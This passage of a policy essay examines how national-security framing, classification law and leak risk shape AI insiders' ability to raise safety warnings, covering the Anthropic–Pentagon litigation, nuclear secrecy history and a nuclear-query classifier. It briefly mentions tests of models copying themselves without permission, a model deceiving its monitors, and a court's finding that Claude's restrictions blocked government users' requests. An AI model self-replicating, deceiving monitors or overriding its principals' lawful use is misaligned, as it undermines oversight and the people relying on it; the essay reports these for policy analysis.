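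Slowing down is a remedy under the first two descriptions and a disadvantage under the third. The third description is incomplete, because a spy who steals a model that its developer can't control probably can't control it either. Officials could reply that a rival might be less careful with the model, or might solve the control problem first and keep the advantage. Both are possible, but the model in the American laboratory would be no safer in either case.

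The engineer may have little say over which description people accept. *High vs. Low AGI* argues that people seldom question abstract threats when they have no direct experience to check them against, and that rivalry with China makes Americans more willing to see commercial AI as a security issue. Almost nobody outside the company has used her model, so an official can describe it more or less as he likes.

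### The case for a security framing

The best-known argument for treating AI as a security matter is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. He had worked there on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Aschenbrenner (2024) called such control an unsolved technical problem, thought failure could be catastrophic, and believed that safety depended on security.

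He argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. China would therefore try to steal the model weights and the research behind them, and a startup could not stop a determined intelligence service. A secure American lead would give the United States time to slow down at the most dangerous stage and work on control, whereas a close race would not. In the chapter *IV. The Project* he added that the country needed "a sane chain of command" and couldn't leave such power to "random CEOs". He predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028.

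The weakest step in the argument is the one about the lead, because a lead helps only if the leader uses it to work on safety. A government that has just told voters that the nation's survival depends on winning would find it hard to pause. China might also respond to a crash program with one of its own.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) takes the argument further, stating that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. It also notes that a US government commission on China has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. The public version is redacted, so readers can't check the claim about penetration. Linwei Ding's theft of Google's files shows that the danger is real, but it is a single case at one company.

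*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also treated AI as a security matter but rejected a Manhattan Project. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expected rivals to sabotage any state that sought sole control of superintelligence, first through espionage and cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing its data centers. They reasoned that no state would try, since every state would know this. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also recommended keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists.

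This version can support restraint, because a state has reason to stop a rival's uncontrollable project before it harms everyone. But it works only if governments can see what their rivals are building and interfere without starting a war. A better training method can be harder to detect than a missile silo, which is visible from satellites, because the method may exist only in a few researchers' heads and files.

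### Aschenbrenner's memo

Aschenbrenner had first tried to raise his concerns about espionage internally at OpenAI. He said in a June 2024 podcast interview that he had written a memo warning that the company's defenses couldn't protect its weights and research secrets from foreign spies. After what he called a major security incident, he shared the memo with board members. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi recounts Aschenbrenner's claim that human resources formally warned him for sharing it and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

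OpenAI fired him that spring. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said the company had told him that raising those concerns was one reason for the firing, and had questioned him about his team's loyalty. OpenAI also accused him of leaking a document with sensitive information. He denied that it was sensitive and described it as ideas about safety planning that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment.

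A spokeswoman for OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns but that they "did not lead to his separation". She also rejected his description of the company's security. The newspaper reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and that the company had not told the FBI because executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. OpenAI said it had dealt with that incident before Aschenbrenner joined, so he may have been talking about a different one.

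Without the personnel file, outsiders can't tell which account of the dismissal is right. Either way, OpenAI relied on its guess about who the hacker was to decide whether to handle the breach internally or report it to counterintelligence officers, and the people making that guess had an interest in keeping the breach private.

### The case against

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has warned for years against describing AI development as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), he and the philosopher Stephen Cave argued that talk of a race is dangerous even when nobody is racing, because it makes caution look like weakness, discourages scientists in rival countries from working together on safety, and may start a real one. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was then pursuing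 superintelligence in the way American advocates claimed.

The security dilemma, a well-known problem in international politics, supports his concern. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes it, one state takes a precaution, other states can't tell whether it is defensive, and the precautions they take in response leave everyone less secure. The Chinese government might see an American project to secure AI laboratories as an attempt to win the AI race.

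*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews formal models of AI races. In one model, a race is especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched, and spending on safety can raise the risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. The danger of close races can support both Aschenbrenner's case for building a bigger lead and Ó hÉigeartaigh's case for getting the competitors to cooperate.

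*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led people to accept lower safety standards for military AI than engineers would for other dangerous systems. If that is right, treating AI safety as a security matter may weaken safety even in the systems that security agencies themselves use.

There are good replies to the critics. A race can do harm without anyone mentioning China. Coxon described researchers in American laboratories carrying on because they feared American competitors. Rivals can also reach agreements about security, as Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did in November 2024 when they agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

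On balance, the security framing suits theft, but the critics seem to have the better argument when the remedy may be to slow down.

### The renamed institutes

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it, among other things, to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models. Within months the center published an unfavorable evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

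The evidence that both governments had replaced safety with security is fairly weak. The American name contains neither word, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, which is nearly the opposite of a securitizing move. The British institute kept studying loss of control. In April 2025 it published tests of whether models can copy themselves without permission, and in July it announced a £15 million program of alignment research. An engineer worried about an uncontrollable model could still find people there who understood the concern, but the institute was no longer an audience for concerns about bias.

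### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is better evidence, because officials used exceptional powers and had to defend their use in court. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In late 2025 it demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

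Anthropic's reasons were partly about safety. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon denied wanting either. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in it, in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

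On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump accused the company of putting "AMERICAN LIVES" at risk and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

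This closely fits the account by Buzan and colleagues. Two speakers with great authority described a contract dispute as a threat to soldiers' lives and took measures well outside ordinary procurement. Bigo's point holds too, because the rest was administration. Civilian agencies, including the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, soon began cutting off access to Claude, and only the courts were divided.

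Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and a different court reviewed each. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026). The statute before her concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The entire rationale for invoking it was a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that the company couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

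The government's remaining claim was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Michael had based this partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing them. She noted that on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael had told Amodei in an email about a contract, "I think we are very close here".

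The second statute is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington left this designation in force while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, two of the three judges upheld it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. He also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

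The judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires hostile intent. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade association, the majority looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, which would not cover a supplier openly enforcing the terms of its contract.

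The Pentagon's best argument doesn't depend on a risk of sabotage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, grants that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. A commander does need to know before a battle whether the software will work. That is a strong reason to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department do so. But it is a weaker reason to forbid contractors from using Claude in non-military work, and Lin found that the statute before her gave Hegseth no power to do that.

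The unreliability of AI models also became an argument against the company that had warned about it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas remarked that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Amodei had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. Yet the Pentagon later signed agreements with other companies whose models are also black boxes.

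One dispute can't show how officials would treat AI safety warnings in general. The parties were bargaining over a contract, and the judges disagreed about whether the government was reacting to Anthropic's speech or to its terms. Officials also kept working with the company on cybersecurity, which suggests that not all of them believed it was a threat. The law may also change. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it.

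### When the concern is the agency's own use

Laboratory staff may know little about how an agency uses their model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude or directly observe how the department used it. Anthropic's engineers could warn that Claude is bad at identifying targets, but they would be unlikely to find out if analysts were using it to search Americans' messages. A contractor's engineer or a government employee is more likely to see that.

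An employee who discovers a safety problem should be careful about how she first raises it. During a military operation, an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's use in it. The court record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about competence, legality or morality. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Michael still wrote in his memo that the question had "further compounded" the company's hostile posture. An informal question to a business contact can evidently reach the agency without the explanation that would have made it harmless, and be taken as a sign of disloyalty. A written report to an inspector general or a congressional committee at least preserves the employee's own words.

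Neither ruling decided what an individual employee may say, but 38 employees of AI companies warned Lin's court that the Pentagon's actions could "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. They hadn't measured this effect, but a company that has watched a competitor lose federal business after a public argument has a reason to want its staff to say less in public.

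Amodei worried partly about surveillance that would be legal, so an employee who saw it might have no violation to report. She has a stronger case if she can contradict something officials have said. Parnell publicly denied any interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, so a congressional committee could question him about that denial if it had a record of such surveillance and its members were cleared to read it.

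## How classification changes what can be said

Classification is a formal government decision, or a statute, that restricts information to authorized people. Members of a congressional committee, for example, may need clearance to read a classified record of surveillance. Classification can bar an insider from discussing one subject but leave her free to discuss a closely related one, so she needs to know roughly what is restricted before she approaches an agency.

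### What the government can classify

Presidents have written most of the American rules on secrecy, and Congress has largely let them. Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) still governed the system in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification.

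An official may classify information under the order only if all of these conditions hold:

- The official has formal authority to classify.
- The government owns the information, controls it, produced it, or had someone else produce it.
- The information falls into a listed category, such as cryptology, intelligence methods, weapons of mass destruction, or scientific and technological matters relating to national security.
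- The official decides that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The expected damage determines whether the official marks the information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret.

The ownership condition keeps most of what AI companies know outside the classification system. Suppose a researcher at a company with no government contracts finds that a model can take over the computers that run water plants. The order's categories include infrastructure vulnerabilities, and publishing the method could obviously do damage. But the company paid for the research and holds the results, so an official can't classify them. Emailing them to the NSA doesn't change that, though the agency can keep its own copy secret and classify whatever its staff write about it. The order doesn't define "control", so a government lawyer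 might argue that a finding comes under government control once an agency receives it, but having a copy gives the agency no obvious authority over the original.

The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 fit the category of cryptology, but Anthropic and OpenAI found them with their own models. This may explain why neither company mentioned an order to keep quiet about them. If companies accepted the clearance rules that the NSA was considering, the agency would gain much of the control that the executive order doesn't give it.

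### How an insider becomes bound

The order does cover information that a company produces for the government under contract. If a contractor's employee creates something she believes needs classifying, she must protect it as if it were already classified and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

Before an employee with a security clearance sees anything classified, she signs a nondisclosure agreement that binds her personally, normally for life. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence also promise to submit related writing for review before they publish it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without review, even though the government had conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained nothing classified. The standard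 agreement still preserves existing rights to communicate with Congress and to report to an inspector general wrongdoing or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

A leak doesn't release her from these promises. Under the order, information stays classified after an unauthorized disclosure, so she may be unable to confirm a fact that newspapers have already published.

An agency can also classify what it learns about a company's model. In June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* ordered officials to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate". Companies take part voluntarily and can give the government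 access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The terms of access can include nondisclosure and "insider-risk" requirements, but the order doesn't specify what these would mean for a company's staff.

Suppose the NSA tells a few cleared employees that their model did far better on the secret tests than on the company's own. They may be unable to share this with the uncleared colleagues who decide whether to release the model, or to explain their reasons if they resign in protest.

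Contracts can restrict contact with Congress as well. *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress* (Wakeman, November 2026) describes a presidential order that requires contractors to report congressional requests and withhold whatever the administration considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts. An executive order can't repeal the statute that protects defense contractors' employees when they report wrongdoing to a member of Congress, but a company that fears for its contracts may discourage them from using that protection.

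An employee can keep some of her freedom to speak by writing a dated account of what she knows before her first classified briefing, and storing it where company rules allow. If the agency then tells her that her finding matches something in a secret file, she can still discuss the finding as far as her duties to her employer allow, but she can't mention the match. Without such a record, she may find it hard to prove what she already knew, and the cautious choice is to stop talking about the subject.

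### The ban on hiding wrongdoing

Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They also must not classify information if they have significant doubt that it needs protection.

Officials are banned from classifying information to hide illegal activity, but their purpose is hard to prove. Suppose an agency illegally uses an AI model to search Americans' messages. A record of the searches will probably also reveal how the agency collects messages, and officials are allowed to classify intelligence methods. An official who wants to hide the illegality can then classify the record and truthfully say that it reveals a method.

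The executive branch is mostly responsible for enforcing the classification order, which creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A person with authorized access may challenge a classification through the agency, and then appeal to a panel of senior officials. If she wins, the head of the agency can appeal to the president, and the information stays secret in the meantime. Members of the public can ask for a declassification review, but they have to know that the record exists. Officials who knowingly or negligently misclassify information can lose their jobs, though their own agencies usually decide whether to punish them.

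The scale of the classification system makes outside checking even harder. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification* notes that the last government-wide figures are for 2017, when officials made 58,501 original decisions to classify information. People made another 49 million derivative decisions, in which they reused information that was already classified. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) then stopped publishing the totals because the agencies' data were so poor.

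Judges can review secrecy claims in some lawsuits, but they tend to defer to the government. After a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948, the widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force replied that releasing it would endanger national security. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. A daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report in 2000. It described serious maintenance failures and revealed little about the plane's secret equipment. An appeals court later declined to find that the Air Force had deceived the judges, because details about the bomber itself might have been sensitive in 1953.

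### Nuclear weapons data

Congress made nuclear weapons an exception to the ownership condition. After the Second World War, these weapons seemed so uniquely destructive that Congress wanted extraordinary measures to slow their spread, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, an Energy Department booklet. The Atomic Energy Act restricts "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and on the use of that material to produce energy. This information, legally called Restricted Data, stays restricted until officials declassify it or move it to another category.

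Many people describe nuclear secrets as "born secret". On this view, a physicist who works out a bomb design alone at home has created classified information, even if no official knows about it.

Under the Energy Department's rules, in the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed to be restricted until an official has assessed it. But if someone produced it privately, without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide that it is Restricted Data, and must do so in writing. The department must then announce the decision publicly, though it can leave out the details, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90*. In 2001 the department used this power to classify parts of SILEX, an Australian company's method of enriching uranium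 with lasers.

The criminal penalties in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* cover anyone who has the data, "lawfully or unlawfully". A person who discloses it intending to injure the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for life. Someone who has reason to believe it will be used that way can get ten years. A lesser offense, in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2277*, requires no intent or belief about how the data will be used. It applies to current and former employees of any federal agency's contractors if they knowingly give Restricted Data to an unauthorized person. The staff of an AI company that sells software to the Pentagon could fall under it, even if they have never worked on anything nuclear.

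### Secrecy orders on patents

The government can also silence private inventors who apply for patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defense agencies review sensitive applications, and the patent office must issue a secrecy order if an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, even if the inventor took no government money. The order blocks the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. A willful violation carries up to two years in prison. In peacetime, orders last a year at a time, but the office can keep renewing them, and thousands are in force. Inventors can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation.

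In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device, at the NSA's request. His university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order after about two months.

An AI company could receive a secrecy order if it tried to patent a new method of breaking codes, but it could avoid one by not applying. Companies also have little reason to patent the findings that most worry insiders, such as evidence that a model deceives its monitors. Secrecy orders therefore matter less to most insiders than a contract or a clearance does.

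### Testing what a model knows about nuclear weapons

The special status of nuclear data creates a problem for AI safety testing. Suppose a tester asks a model how to design part of a warhead and gets a confident answer. She probably can't tell whether it is right. The people who can tell usually learned the correct answer from classified documents, and they would disclose a secret if they told her the model was right. The Energy Department has a "no comment" policy to stop its people from confirming nuclear information in this way.

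Anthropic dealt with this by letting the government do the testing. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment. The NNSA later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In November 2024, Firstpost noted that Anthropic had not disclosed any findings, because of the nature of the work.

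After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. According to Anthropic, the NNSA supplied a list of warning signs, written so that the company's staff could lawfully read it. Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations, so it generated artificial ones, and the agency checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the conversations about weapons and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent.

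Those figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test conversations were worrying. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, which would leave only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier could get all 80 right and still have a false alarm rate of up to about 4 percent. At that rate, most alarms in ordinary use could be false, because almost nobody is asking how to build a bomb. Anthropic did find that the classifier flagged harmless discussions of news from the Middle East.

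Outsiders can learn a lot about the filter, but without clearance they can't check whether the NNSA's list includes the right warning signs, or how much help Claude would give a bomb-maker if the filter failed. An Anthropic employee who thought the company had ignored an alarming result could take it to the NNSA or the Energy Department's inspector general, but publishing the transcript might be a crime.

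It is also unclear whether a model's answer can be Restricted Data. The legal definition covers it with the words "all data", but because a private company's model produced the answer, the Energy Department's rules seem to require a written decision from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to classify it. An employee shouldn't rely on the absence of such a decision to publish an answer that looks correct.

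### Szilard and the physicists' silence

Scientists tried to keep nuclear secrets before any government required it. In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, realized that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous amounts of energy. He applied for a patent on the idea and in 1936 assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

In early 1939 physicists learned that uranium atoms could split, and urgently wanted to know whether the splitting released neutrons that could split more atoms. On February 2, Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, suggesting they might keep the answer from the Germans. In March, Szilard and Enrico Fermi both found extra neutrons in experiments at Columbia University, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication.

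Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his team's results. The team had already published its discovery that fission releases neutrons, and he pointed out that the American press was discussing the subject. On April 22 the team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, which was too high but made a chain reaction look likely. Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the German army about the possibility of an explosive far more powerful than any in use.

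Scientists cooperated more readily after war broke out. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee, which asked authors to hold back the sensitive ones. Journals could later print a withheld paper with the date they had received it, so its authors didn't lose credit for the discovery. The system started slightly too late to stop a June 1940 paper on element 93, which pointed the way to plutonium.

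The silence may have misled the Germans about graphite. Fermi's group had shown that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and would work in a reactor. Szilard persuaded Fermi, after an argument, not to publish the measurement. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured impure graphite and concluded that it would not work. The Germans chose heavy water, which was scarce, and never built a working reactor. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's mistake mattered, since some German scientists suspected impurities and the army worried about the cost of purer graphite. But publishing Fermi's figure would have made the mistake easier to spot.

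A halt in publication can also reveal secret work. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on fission, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 that the Allies must be working on a bomb. Soviet spies had already reported the British project, so his letter was not the only warning. An AI laboratory that publishes freely and then stops publishing on one subject could reveal its interest in the same way.

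### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

By 1945 the government required the physicists to keep silent, and some of them wanted to warn people about the bomb they had helped to build. On June 11, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, finished a report for the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. They argued that using the bomb on Japan without warning would start an arms race and make it harder to agree on international control of nuclear weapons. They proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of observers from many countries.

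Franck took the report to Washington but couldn't see Stimson. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago project, left it at Stimson's office with a note pointing out that the report didn't consider the lives that using the bomb might save. On June 16, a panel of four scientists, including Compton, advised that they could see no acceptable alternative to direct military use. On June 1, a committee of senior officials had already recommended an attack without warning. It isn't clear that Stimson ever read the report.

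Szilard then organized a petition to President Harry Truman, dated July 17, which 70 scientists signed. It asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed public terms of surrender, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities. The petition went through army channels to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. His staff delivered it to Stimson's office on August 1, five days before the United States bombed Hiroshima, and Truman probably never saw it.

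The Franck Report and Szilard's petition were both about policy and contained no instructions for making a weapon. Before Hiroshima, there was still a good reason to keep them secret, because publishing either would have told Japan that the bomb existed. That reason mostly disappeared on August 6, 1945. But when Szilard tried to publish the petition that month, the army classified it and told him that releasing it would break his secrecy agreement. The army objected partly because the petition implied internal dissension in the project. Under today's executive order, an official couldn't classify it for that reason. The Franck Report appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in May 1946, with some deletions, but the public had to wait more than a decade to read the petition.

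The delay kept a good forecast from the public in late 1945, when Americans were arguing about how to control nuclear weapons. Franck's group had written that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years. Groves, whose opinion was public, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. The Soviets tested one in August 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project.

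Nobody who read the scientists' warnings had to answer them. Even so, an open channel might not have changed the decision to bomb Hiroshima. Officials had largely made up their minds before the scientists wrote, and some of the scientists' well-informed colleagues disagreed with them.

### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Its author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot with no security clearance and little scientific training. He spent about six months reading public documents, visiting weapons factories and interviewing scientists, and worked out the main ideas behind the bomb. He wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens from debating nuclear policy.

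The Energy Department obtained a draft of an article for *The Progressive* and declared parts of it Restricted Data. It offered to rewrite the article, but the editors refused. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government relied on the section of the Atomic Energy Act that lets it ask a court to prevent a violation. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March. He doubted that readers needed technical details to debate nuclear policy, and feared that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. In 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case partly because no statute had authorized an injunction there.

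The magazine argued that its information was already public. Government experts replied that nobody had put that information together in one public document. Much of this argument took place in secret. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, refused a security clearance on principle, so he couldn't read some of the evidence about his own article.

The injunction blocked publication for about six months. In May a researcher found weapons reports, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected nuclear weapons information, set out similar ideas in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A Madison newspaper printed it on September 16, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. Because the case was over, no higher court decided whether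 the government can constitutionally restrict "born secret" information that a private citizen has worked out.

The government's lawsuit confirmed to foreign weapons designers that Morland was broadly right. It is hard to show that the article did any harm, partly because a hydrogen bomb needs a working fission bomb to set it off, and anyone who has one already employs good physicists. But the government's point about combining public facts had some merit. An explanation of how facts fit together is more useful than a list of them, and under the current executive order officials can classify a compilation of unclassified facts if it reveals something new and meets the order's other conditions.

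AI models make this problem worse because they can do in minutes some of the reading that took Morland months. If a model assembles a weapon design from public sources, the company can't assume the design is harmless just because the sources were public. But if officials order the company to suppress the design and the order becomes known, they confirm that the design is worth having.

### When secrecy is worth the cost

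Secrecy is most useful when it withholds a method long enough for people to respond. This was true of Fermi's graphite measurement, and it is true of the cryptographic attacks of December 2026, because system owners can use the delay to replace the weak cryptography. The delay may be short, since Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses separately. Another laboratory could plausibly find them too, just as Joliot-Curie's team found the neutrons without Szilard's help.

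Classification is poorly suited to short delays. An official who can't set an earlier date must normally mark information for declassification after ten years, and may choose up to 25. A company can replace a model several times in a year. A classified test result could therefore stay secret long after it stopped being useful to an attacker, even though it would still help people find out whether the company had ignored it.

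Losing outside review does more harm when experts disagree. Independent cryptographers could assess Anthropic's published attack on lattice-based encryption, but not the attacks that the companies withheld. If the agency's experts have misjudged how dangerous the withheld attacks are, the people most likely to notice haven't seen the evidence.

An insider should be more willing to accept secrecy for a weapon design or a working attack than for a warning that her company can't control its models. Most of the people best able to assess a control problem work outside the intelligence agencies, and she can often describe the problem usefully without dangerous detail. If an agency offers to discuss it in a classified briefing, she can first ask for an unclassified meeting and put her concern in writing there. Once she has heard the agency's secret assessment, she may find it hard to explain in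 public why she still disagrees.

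## How disclosed information leaks

An insider who reports a danger in confidence can't be sure the report will stay confidential. Someone may steal it, release it by mistake or pass it on deliberately. A dangerous method, such as the recipe for a pathogen, could reach people who would use it, and anyone could be harmed. Company secrets, such as a training method, could reach rivals. That would mainly cost the company money, though it could also help a less careful developer build a dangerous model. If the insider's name reaches her employer, she may lose her job.

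### Exposure with each recipient

| What leaks | The public | A civilian regulator | A security agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous methods | Everyone has them once someone publishes them | Hackers, careless sharing, open-records releases | Foreign spies, staff who leak |
| Company secrets | Rivals read them the same day | Hackers, open-records releases | Foreign spies, contractors who also compete with the company |
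| The insider's identity | A journalist can withhold it, but documents may give it away | Investigators may reveal it when they question the company | Officials in regular contact with the company may reveal it |

Withholding a source's name is often not enough to keep the source anonymous. In 2017 Reality Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor, anonymously mailed The Intercept a classified report on Russian hacking of American election systems. A reporter showed the government a copy to check that it was genuine. Creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed the report, and the NSA found from its records that six people had. Of the six, only Winner had emailed The Intercept from her work computer. FBI agents arrested her before the article appeared.

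Regulators make similar mistakes. During an investigation of Pipeline Trading Systems, which ended in a 2011 settlement, an SEC lawyer showed an executive a notebook that an informant had supplied, and the executive recognized the handwriting. The intelligence officer who filed a complaint about President Trump in 2019 used the official confidential procedure, but Trump's allies still publicized the name of the man they believed had filed it.

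Disclosing company secrets to the Pentagon carries an unusual risk, because the Pentagon buys from several competing AI companies. An official who doesn't understand a report about one company's model might ask another company's engineers for help. Confidentiality rules should stop the official from sharing the details, but the engineers could still infer from the question what to investigate.

### Counting the people who know

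Suppose that each of n people who hold a secret has the same chance, p, of leaking it in a given year. One person keeps it with probability 1 − p. If the n people act independently, all of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them leaks it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each holder independently has an illustrative 0.5 percent chance of leaking the information each year, the chance of a leak within a year is about 9.5 percent for 20 holders and 86.5 percent for 400. Adding years raises the risk in the same way as adding people, so if 20 people have to keep the secret for ten years, the chance of a leak is about 63 percent.

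Nobody knows p, the chance that a given person who knows a secret will leak it in a given year. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated it from three secrets that came out: the NSA's PRISM surveillance program; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and unreliable forensic work at the FBI. His estimates range from about 4 to 250 in a million. Even at the highest estimate, the chance of a leak in a given year is only about 0.5 percent if 20 people know the secret and 9 percent if 400 do.

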